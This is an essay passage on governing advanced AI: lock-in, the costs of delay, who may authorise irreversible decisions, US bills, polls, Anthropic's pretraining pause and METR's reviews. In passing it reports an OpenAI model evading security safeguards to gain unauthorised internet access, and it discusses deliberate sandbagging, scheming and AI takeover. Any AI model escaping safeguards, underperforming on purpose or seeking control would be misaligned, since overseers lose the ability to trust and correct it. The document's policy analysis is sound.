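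Software does not age, and error correction lets people copy a digital file indefinitely without accumulating mistakes. A regime could therefore store an exact account of its values, along with AI systems that hold them, and check every later decision against the original. AI systems could also serve as its police, army and civil service, leaving no human subordinates to rebel. "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022) concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill similarly fears that the values dominant when such AI arrives could last indefinitely, even if they are badly mistaken.

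The claim that an institution could last a million years is extraordinary. National constitutions have had about a 3.6% chance of being replaced each year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million, some 50,000 times lower. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century. He describes his treatment of it, which then relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, as "pretty hand-wavy".

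The best reason to doubt the argument is that it holds only if one institution, or a stable alliance, dominates the world. Several powers with advanced AI would keep competing, and each would have to change to keep up. Finnveden and his co-authors mainly argue that permanent lock-in would be possible, and they leave open how likely anyone is to achieve that dominance.

A perfect record of values may also leave questions open. Someone has to apply old words to situations their writers never imagined, as German judges do with "dignity", and two faithful copies of the same AI might reach different conclusions after different experiences. The regime would also need AI that reliably kept the goals it was given, which developers cannot yet guarantee. If they failed, the AI might lock in goals that nobody chose.

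These doubts count much more against a regime lasting a million years than against one lasting 500. A regime has an even chance of lasting 500 years if its risk of ending is 0.14% a year, about 26 times lower than the risk for constitutions. A regime that never had to replace a dying leader or fear a mutiny might have a risk that low. About 20 generations would live under it in 500 years, so the case for caution doesn't depend on it lasting a million.

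### What delay would lose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about how long people should wait for powerful technology, depending on whose interests he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered everyone who might ever live if humanity spread into space. Delay would prevent an enormous number of these lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

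Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, added a second aim, that the benefits should come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only the interests of living people. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide when to have dangerous surgery.

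His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect 1,400 more years. Suppose launching it has a probability x of killing everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97% would be acceptable. The result depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

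A more realistic version of the choice lets people wait for safety research to reduce the risk. Bostrom finds that the best delay is then usually months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can test the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% now, waiting a year at the model's death rate is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk to below about 18%, whereas at the actual death rate reducing it to 19.4% is enough. Living people therefore have reason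 to accept somewhat longer delays than the model implies, if safety research is making progress.

The larger objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom does this deliberately, and warns that the calculation does not by itself imply any policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as mostly favouring haste, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. If people not yet born count at all, a high risk of extinction is much harder to justify, because accepting it would endanger their whole existence to lengthen the lives of people already here.

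Even so, a delay would mean more deaths, mostly among the old, the sick and the poor. The best way to reduce them may be to pursue AI's benefits without building the dangerous systems. Bostrom accepts that people could wait much longer for superintelligence if narrower AI or ordinary medicine produced effective treatments for ageing. A pause that covered only the most general systems would lead to fewer deaths than one that also stopped medical AI.

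A careful developer that waits may also lose its lead to a less careful one. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive work underground or towards less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. The loss would be permanent if whoever came first could keep everyone else from catching up. But every competitor can use this argument, and if they all do, they all go faster. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn expect developers in such a race to spend less on safety and be less willing to accept delays. Even a developer that moves fast could lose its lead if a rival stole the finished model, as forecasters at the AI Futures Project think China might.

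### Current forecasts

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

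Eight days later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he considered it unlikely but realistic that humanity would pass a point of no return that year. He also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

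These forecasts deserve attention, but they have been unstable. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's central estimate for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's estimates barely changed in August, but three months later it revised them because METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Broader surveys used to give much later dates. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers whose median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. Mowshowitz sensibly advises making plans that would not fail whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later.

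### Where the four precedents fit badly

**Competition.** Finland's parliament could take its time over the Onkalo nuclear waste repository because no other country would gain by burying its waste first. AI companies have competitors to watch, and one that holds back may see another release something similar within months. Solar geoengineering is the closest of the four cases to AI in this respect, since a single actor could impose cooling on everyone. But that actor would need about two decades to build its aircraft, and everyone could see them.

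If the November forecasts are right, AI could go from assisting researchers to replacing them, and then to far surpassing them, between two of France's five-yearly reviews of the Cigéo nuclear waste repository. By comparison, Britain took more than six years to go from allowing an exception for mitochondrial donation to approving the regulations, then waited another decade for the first clinical results.

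Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through a series of advances that gradually become part of the economy, rather than being launched at a single moment. Such a series can be irreversible even if each step looks reversible. If a government hands ten essential tasks to AI and has an independent 95% chance of being able to take back each one, its chance of being able to take back all ten is about 60%.

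Tierp's refusal kept SKB from drilling there, but no community can protect itself from advanced AI by refusing to host a data centre. A company that is turned away can build elsewhere, and the finished model will affect the community just as much. People near the Kiruna launch site were in the same position, since they could stop a balloon launch but not the technology.

There is no agreed point at which decisions about advanced AI become irreversible. Sealing a tunnel, transferring an embryo and ratifying an amendment each happen on a known date, so a law can require consent beforehand. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course on AI. If so, a rule requiring consent before the irreversible step would never take effect unless someone had chosen a measurable threshold in advance.

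Only some of the five AI decisions lack a clear date. A company publishes a model's weights on a particular day, so someone can require it to answer questions or obtain approval first. There is no particular day when a society becomes dependent on AI, or when an official starts approving whatever the system recommends, so it is harder to require review beforehand.

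## Who may authorise irreversible decisions about advanced AI

Few laws yet require anyone's approval for an irreversible decision about AI, even one made on a specific date, so the leaders of a handful of companies make most of these decisions.

### Who decides now

Company leaders choose what to train, how to use a new model internally and when to release it. They answer to boards and investors, and in a few companies to a non-profit or trust with a public purpose, but the public elects none of these people.

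Governments mostly regulate what AI companies disclose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks explaining how they will manage severe risks. A company that publishes one still decides for itself whether to take an irreversible step.

Some governments can keep an AI model off their market. China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, and the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But these powers mainly concern products offered in China or the EU, not how an American company uses a model internally.

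### The June order and the withdrawn models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to arrange early government access to powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

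The scheme has two gaps. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking, even if people could not shut it down. And because the 30 days come just before release, a company could use a model internally for months before the government saw it.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to issue an order that led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen this method find only a few minor, known software flaws, and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new models.

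The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access by the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). According to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Under government pressure, OpenAI initially offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that officials had vetted. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the supposedly voluntary scheme was involuntary licensing.

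The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

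The June withdrawal shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours. But neither the company nor the public could check whether the decision was justified, so its claim to legitimacy was weak even if officials were right about the danger.

### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would put such powers into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

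| Bill | Who could say no, and when | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government could block a dangerous model, but releases would not generally need approval | Revised version, without a Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, before release, because every advanced model would need approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary could block release, and could issue emergency orders to halt work | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

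The main difference between FRONTIER and MONITOR is that if officials do nothing, the company can release the model under FRONTIER but has to wait under MONITOR. MONITOR's default is safer for publishing weights, but it could delay harmless models if the regulator is slow.

Both bills rely on independent organisations to check models. SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used internally or released. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. SAFE is therefore the only one of the three that directly addresses both the release of a dangerous model and a gradual loss of control.

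The definition of danger also matters. July's version of FRONTIER defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). This would not cover a country slowly becoming unable to function without AI, because there would be no such incident. Regulators also need reliable tests, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising an earlier proposal, warned that methods for measuring loss of control and AI self-improvement did not yet exist.

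None of the three bills is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. By then, the AI Futures Project expects AI to have overtaken the best human researchers.

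### Waiting for scientific agreement and public support

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Rost reports that over 133,000 people have signed it and that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026. The Lords, an unelected chamber, can press ministers for answers in a debate but cannot impose a moratorium.

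The best argument for the statement is that nobody could escape the consequences of a failure. A patient may accept a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not perform it on everyone in a city just because some residents agreed. Waiting also leaves later people free to build superintelligence, while building it could take away their choice. Some people at AI companies also support slowing down. In July, more than 1,300 AI company employees, including chief executives, asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

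Deciding when to end the ban would be difficult. "Strong" support could mean 51% or 80%, in one country or in all of them, and the statement does not specify who would judge. Researchers might also need to study very capable systems before they could agree that superintelligence was safe. In that case, the ban would prevent some of the research needed to lift it, as bans on embryo editing can. Much of the harm would fall on people who might have benefited from earlier cures.

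### Letting elected governments license it

Supporters of licensing can reply that democracies do not hold a referendum on every reactor or medicine. An elected government can force a company to disclose information and hire experts to examine it, and voters can remove a government that decides badly. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. It argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. Schiff (2026) makes a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, citing Congress's failure to regulate social media.

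Even Anthropic, which objected to the June order, supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill the company later circulated was weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. This is a good reason for lawmakers not to leave the details to the companies they regulate.

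Governments have conflicts of interest too. One stated aim of the June order is American "global AI dominance", and officials who want their country to lead in AI have a reason to approve a risky model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* also criticises the administration's reliance on broad executive discretion. Publishing the reasons for decisions, using independent testers and allowing appeals to a court would reduce these problems.

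Regulators can usually withdraw a medicine they were wrong to approve, which makes their mistakes easier to accept. Similarly, an elected government has a good claim to license an AI model that its developer can switch off. Its claim is much weaker for a system that nobody could stop, because the next government could not reverse a mistaken approval.

### Leaving it to developers and customers

Some people would let developers proceed under ordinary law. Anthropic said that the government had recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users' willingness to use the model is evidence that they value it. Competition gives customers alternatives and makes it harder for one company to dominate. A licensing office could favour the government's friends or punish its critics.

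Free speech is another concern. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should protect speech anyway. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House once described oversight of models as overreach that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The June withdrawal gives some support to the concern about overreach, since customers lost access for over two weeks without a full public explanation.

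Using a product does not show that people accept the risks it creates for others. Someone may use AI at work only to keep up with colleagues who use it. Nor can product use show that people not yet born accept those risks, since they are not customers.

Courts can make companies pay for harm, which works well if the harm is limited and someone survives to sue. But if a release could cause $10 trillion of damage and the company is worth $1 trillion, the company can pay for only a tenth of the damage, so the threat of lawsuits will deter it too little. Markets and ordinary law work well for deciding which writing assistant people want, but they cannot authorise a risk to everyone.

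### Letting AI decide

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Developers could make AI more compassionate and scrupulous than people, and it could understand problems better and respond to dangers that develop too fast for any human to handle. Past societies made terrible moral mistakes, such as systematic discrimination and needless wars, and ours is probably making some too. AI that reflected carefully on moral questions might avoid such mistakes.

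The essay sets six conditions for such a handover. People would need strong evidence that the AI was not scheming, that it was good at philosophy and that it would revise its values for good reasons. The AI would also need stable preferences, enough intelligence for the task and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry about democracy by arguing that what matters may be how good decisions are, not who makes them. Voters already delegate to representatives, children cannot vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should choose which treatments to develop. In addition, most future minds may be digital, so keeping power with humans could exclude many more beings than it protects. One compromise would leave humans in charge of the solar system and let AI decide what to do with the rest of space.

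This is a serious argument, because a fair vote can still lead to disaster. But Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's objection that knowing best does not make someone the boss. A doctor may know which operation is best and still need the patient's consent. People might also never regain the power they had given to AI, whereas voters can remove representatives, and children grow up and get the vote. Raz's idea that authority can rest on good results does not solve this problem, because people must be able to judge whether following the authority serves them.

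Giving each digital mind a vote would let anyone who could run a billion copies of a system outvote a country. Humans would also have to decide whether the AI met the six conditions, and they could not get the authority for that decision from the AI they were judging. The essay is therefore better at explaining why a handover might be good than who could approve it. But according to the essay, people would at some point have to give AI control of the legal system. They could hold a vote before that step.

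### What polls and citizens' assemblies can authorise

The Future of Life Institute, Gallup and the campaign group ControlAI, which commissioned YouGov, have polled the public about AI. The questions below are paraphrased.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute: 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% wanted none until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever; 5% favoured fast, unregulated development |
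| Gallup: 3,128 US adults, spring 2025 | Should government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development is slower? | 80% yes |
| YouGov for ControlAI: 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Should "smarter-than-human" AI be outlawed? | 60% in favour |

Hashim and colleagues also mention a newer poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. The results point the same way, but two of the organisations in the table campaign for restrictions, and what each result shows depends on how the question was worded. The institute's 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who would never accept it. Gallup asked about safety rules in general, so its 80% does not show support for a ban.

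These polls are good evidence that superintelligence does not now have strong public support in the United States or Britain. Even if the results were reversed, they would not amount to authorisation, because respondents answer in a few minutes, know that their answers have no direct effect, and cannot consent for people in other countries or people not yet born.

A citizens' assembly can give people time to learn about an issue. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to advise on AI in the European Union. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic already used. Neither group had the power to permit or forbid an AI system, and in the American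 exercise the developer, Anthropic, helped frame the question.

An assembly could still usefully judge whether a proposed AI system's benefits justify its risks, or what evidence of public support a government should require. Its members are too few to consent for everyone else. A parliament could let an assembly force a delay or a referendum, but should not let the assembly's approval replace a safety review or a vote by elected representatives.

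### Hosts, vetoes and the right to withdraw

Unlike a waste repository, advanced AI has no single host community, so whom to ask depends on what the system will do.

| Decision | Who should have to agree | When they could still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Making a public service depend on AI | The people it serves, through their council or parliament | While trained staff and another system remain |
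| Publishing dangerous weights | Governments of the countries exposed, after independent tests | Until publication |
| Building a system that people may be unable to stop | In principle everyone, since nobody can stay out | Before anyone builds it |
| Giving AI final authority | The people it would govern, by constitutional procedure | While they can judge its work and replace it |

A city can therefore hold a meaningful vote on using AI to allocate housing if it keeps enough staff to take the work back. It would have no practical way to withdraw if the contract let the supplier delete the records or if nobody remembered how to do the job. Approval to test a system should not count as approval to depend on it. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation made a similar distinction when it agreed only to an assessment.

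The table omits the decision to let a small group gain lasting power, because no present majority has the authority to take self-government away from later generations. The same objection applies to giving AI permanent final authority, even by referendum.

For a system that could escape control, giving every country a veto would come closest to local consent. But if each of the 193 UN members had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance of them all agreeing would be about 14%. Requiring universal consent would in practice mean a ban. That may be right for a system likely to cause extinction, but it would be a bad rule for ordinary models, since one government could block a useful medical tool for everyone.

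### Can one country decide for the rest?

American voters can authorise Congress to license American companies, but they cannot give away other people's rights. A US licence would make it lawful to release an advanced AI model in the United States, but it would not give people in Kenya any reason to accept the danger. Other governments could ban the model at home but might not be able to keep out its effects, just as they could not keep out particles released by a "free driver", an actor that starts solar geoengineering on its own.

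A refusal also has limits, because the United States could stop its own companies from publishing weights but could not stop Moonshot from publishing K3 in China. It can still cut off foreigners' access to American models. The June ban included citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), and their governments had no vote on it. An ally that relies on American AI for a public service therefore depends on American officials as well as on the company that supplies it.

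International law already requires states to take reasonable care that activities under their control do not seriously harm other countries. This gives a threatened country grounds to demand information and safeguards, and perhaps compensation later, but not a general veto. Compensation is also useless if the harm destroys the institutions that would pay it.

No international body has a clear mandate to license advanced AI. The UN General Assembly represents nearly every country but cannot normally bind them. In 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. The panel could help show whether scientists agree about safety, but it cannot approve or forbid an AI system. The Council of Europe's AI treaty binds only the countries that join it and contains no procedure for approving models.

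The UN Security Council comes closest to having authority over such decisions, because it can impose binding duties on all UN members in response to a threat to international peace. In 2004 it required every state to help keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, which include the United States and China. If those two agreed, they might persuade the Council to forbid a dangerous type of system everywhere. The Council would have a much weaker claim to authorise such a system, because most of the people exposed to its risks live in countries without a seat.

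## Keeping decisions about advanced AI open to revision

Whoever approves a decision about advanced AI may be wrong, so the approval should let people change course later. The earlier cases offer safeguards for this, though most would have to work much faster for AI.

### Stages and expiring permissions

A developer trains a powerful model, uses it inside the company, sells access to it, and perhaps publishes its weights or lets it run an essential service. A law could require a new decision before each of these steps, based on what people had learned from the previous one. The early steps matter because a model can do harm or be stolen before any customer sees it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies assess the risks each time they start training one of the most capable models or using one internally. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which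 already reviews models before internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

A company could get around such reviews by taking small steps. Suppose the law requires a new review only when a model scores at least 10% higher than the one before. After ten versions, each scoring 9% higher than the last, the model would score 2.4 times as high as the one regulators examined. The law should therefore measure the 10% from the last version that had a full review. It is also harder to refuse a model once a company has spent billions on it, as with a half-built repository, so the most demanding review should come before training.

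Permissions could also expire after a fixed time. As Jefferson saw with laws, an expiry date makes people who want to continue argue their case again. The terms would have to be short. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, so a three-year permit would outlast the evidence for it. Regulators would be reluctant to refuse renewal if that meant stopping all of a company's work, so a company whose permission expires should instead return to an earlier model and earlier working arrangements.

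Expiry dates fail if officials renew permissions out of habit, as Congress renews its rider on embryo editing, or if nobody can manage without the system. They also have no effect on model weights that a company has already published.

### Being able to withdraw a model

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but only while it controls every copy. Theft of the weights would permanently end that control, so keeping the decision to deploy the model reversible requires protecting them. The developer also needs to have an older model ready to take over and to practise switching to it.

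Practising the withdrawal of a model matters because a safeguard can exist on paper without working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A company could find similar gaps in its withdrawal plan by running a drill in which it switches off a model for a day and looks for copies still running.

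After a model is switched off, the code it wrote stays in use, and so do any later models it helped to train. Anthropic assesses the risk of "diffuse sandbagging", in which AI deliberately does many tasks a little badly. A company that discovered this might have to check or redo months of research, and it could do so only if it had recorded which system did what.

### Keeping services running without AI

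People can withdraw AI from an essential service only if they can still provide the service another way. Suppose a benefits office has 400 trained caseworkers when it hands their work to AI, and needs 200 to provide a basic service without it. If the office stops recruiting and 8% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, their number will fall below 200 in the ninth year, and those still there will be out of practice long before then.

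The office could keep recruiting a few people and have them run one district without AI for a month each year. A levy on the AI contract could pay for this, as reactor owners pay into a fund for their waste. The money should be kept in a separate account, because a reserve of trained staff looks wasteful in any year when nothing goes wrong. A second AI supplier would be cheaper and would protect against the loss of one model, but not against a fault shared by all models of that type. Governments probably cannot afford to keep a human reserve for every service, so they should start with those whose failure would kill people or leave them without food within weeks.

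### The pause of late 2026

Delay is another way to keep a choice open. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

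Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained internet access without authorisation.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people taking part or understanding how they do it.

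Anthropic's delay has a minimum length and a purpose, but the passage announcing it, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), includes no standard for how good security and alignment must be before training starts. One reader asked whether the pause might be part of Anthropic's normal cycle, with the company having finished pretraining one generation and now refining it before starting the next. Moving 100 employees is some evidence against this, but outsiders cannot easily check. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

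Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested something closer to a written condition, in which developers would agree on limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score generally means a more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other measures, partly because companies could game perplexity. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z, though it would presumably have high perplexity on ordinary text and so appear weaker than it was. Someone would also have to define Pachocki's milestone and judge whether it had been met, as with the conditions for ending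 a ban on embryo editing.

### How much time the pause buys

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, in which AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters run the model with and without a policy and compare when AI reaches a given level. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the model produces a wide range of answers, and the median is the middle one.

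The effect is small mainly because the delay stops one activity while other research continues. Researchers keep finding better methods, which they can use when the model starts training in January. In the simulation, only about 5–7% of the 42 days turns into a lasting delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to every new model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates.

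| Waiting period | Delay until AI research is fully automated | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", and 126 days is about a third of a year.

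The two analyses use the same model, so they are not independent. The model's results depend on how much each new system speeds up research, which outsiders can hardly measure. Delay is also only part of the benefit. If Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent a theft of the weights, the pause would have been worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. A delay of 2 to 3 days would do very little harm to patients waiting for cures.

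Critics mainly object that the measures are too small for the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

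Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing them that far would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. If he is right, a 14-day wait is useful mostly as practice for a much longer one.

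### Who could judge that conditions are met

A condition for ending a pause is only as reliable as whoever checks that it has been met. The evaluation group METR has come closest to filling this role for Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

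This finding provides little evidence about the next model. If a system is safe because it is weak, its more capable successors may not be, which is another reason for permissions to expire.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For its next assessment, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it learned. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment.

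The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. It may have had good reasons, but a company should not be able to move a threshold while someone is deciding whether its models have crossed it.

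*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to AI companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties. Anthropic can also take away any power METR has over it. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings counts in its favour, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement after a finding it disliked.

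Even a fully independent evaluator would lack good tests. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. A government could make evaluators independent fairly quickly by appointing them and paying them from a levy on the industry, but that would not give them better tests. The law should therefore specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, and if the step could not be undone, the company should have to wait.

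### Values as a form of entrenchment

Developers also write down values for their AI systems and train the systems to follow them. This is a kind of entrenchment, because values instilled now could shape decisions long after the people who wrote them are gone. A company can rewrite the document whenever it likes, without anyone's vote, but it may be much harder to change a system that already holds power or one that people have downloaded.

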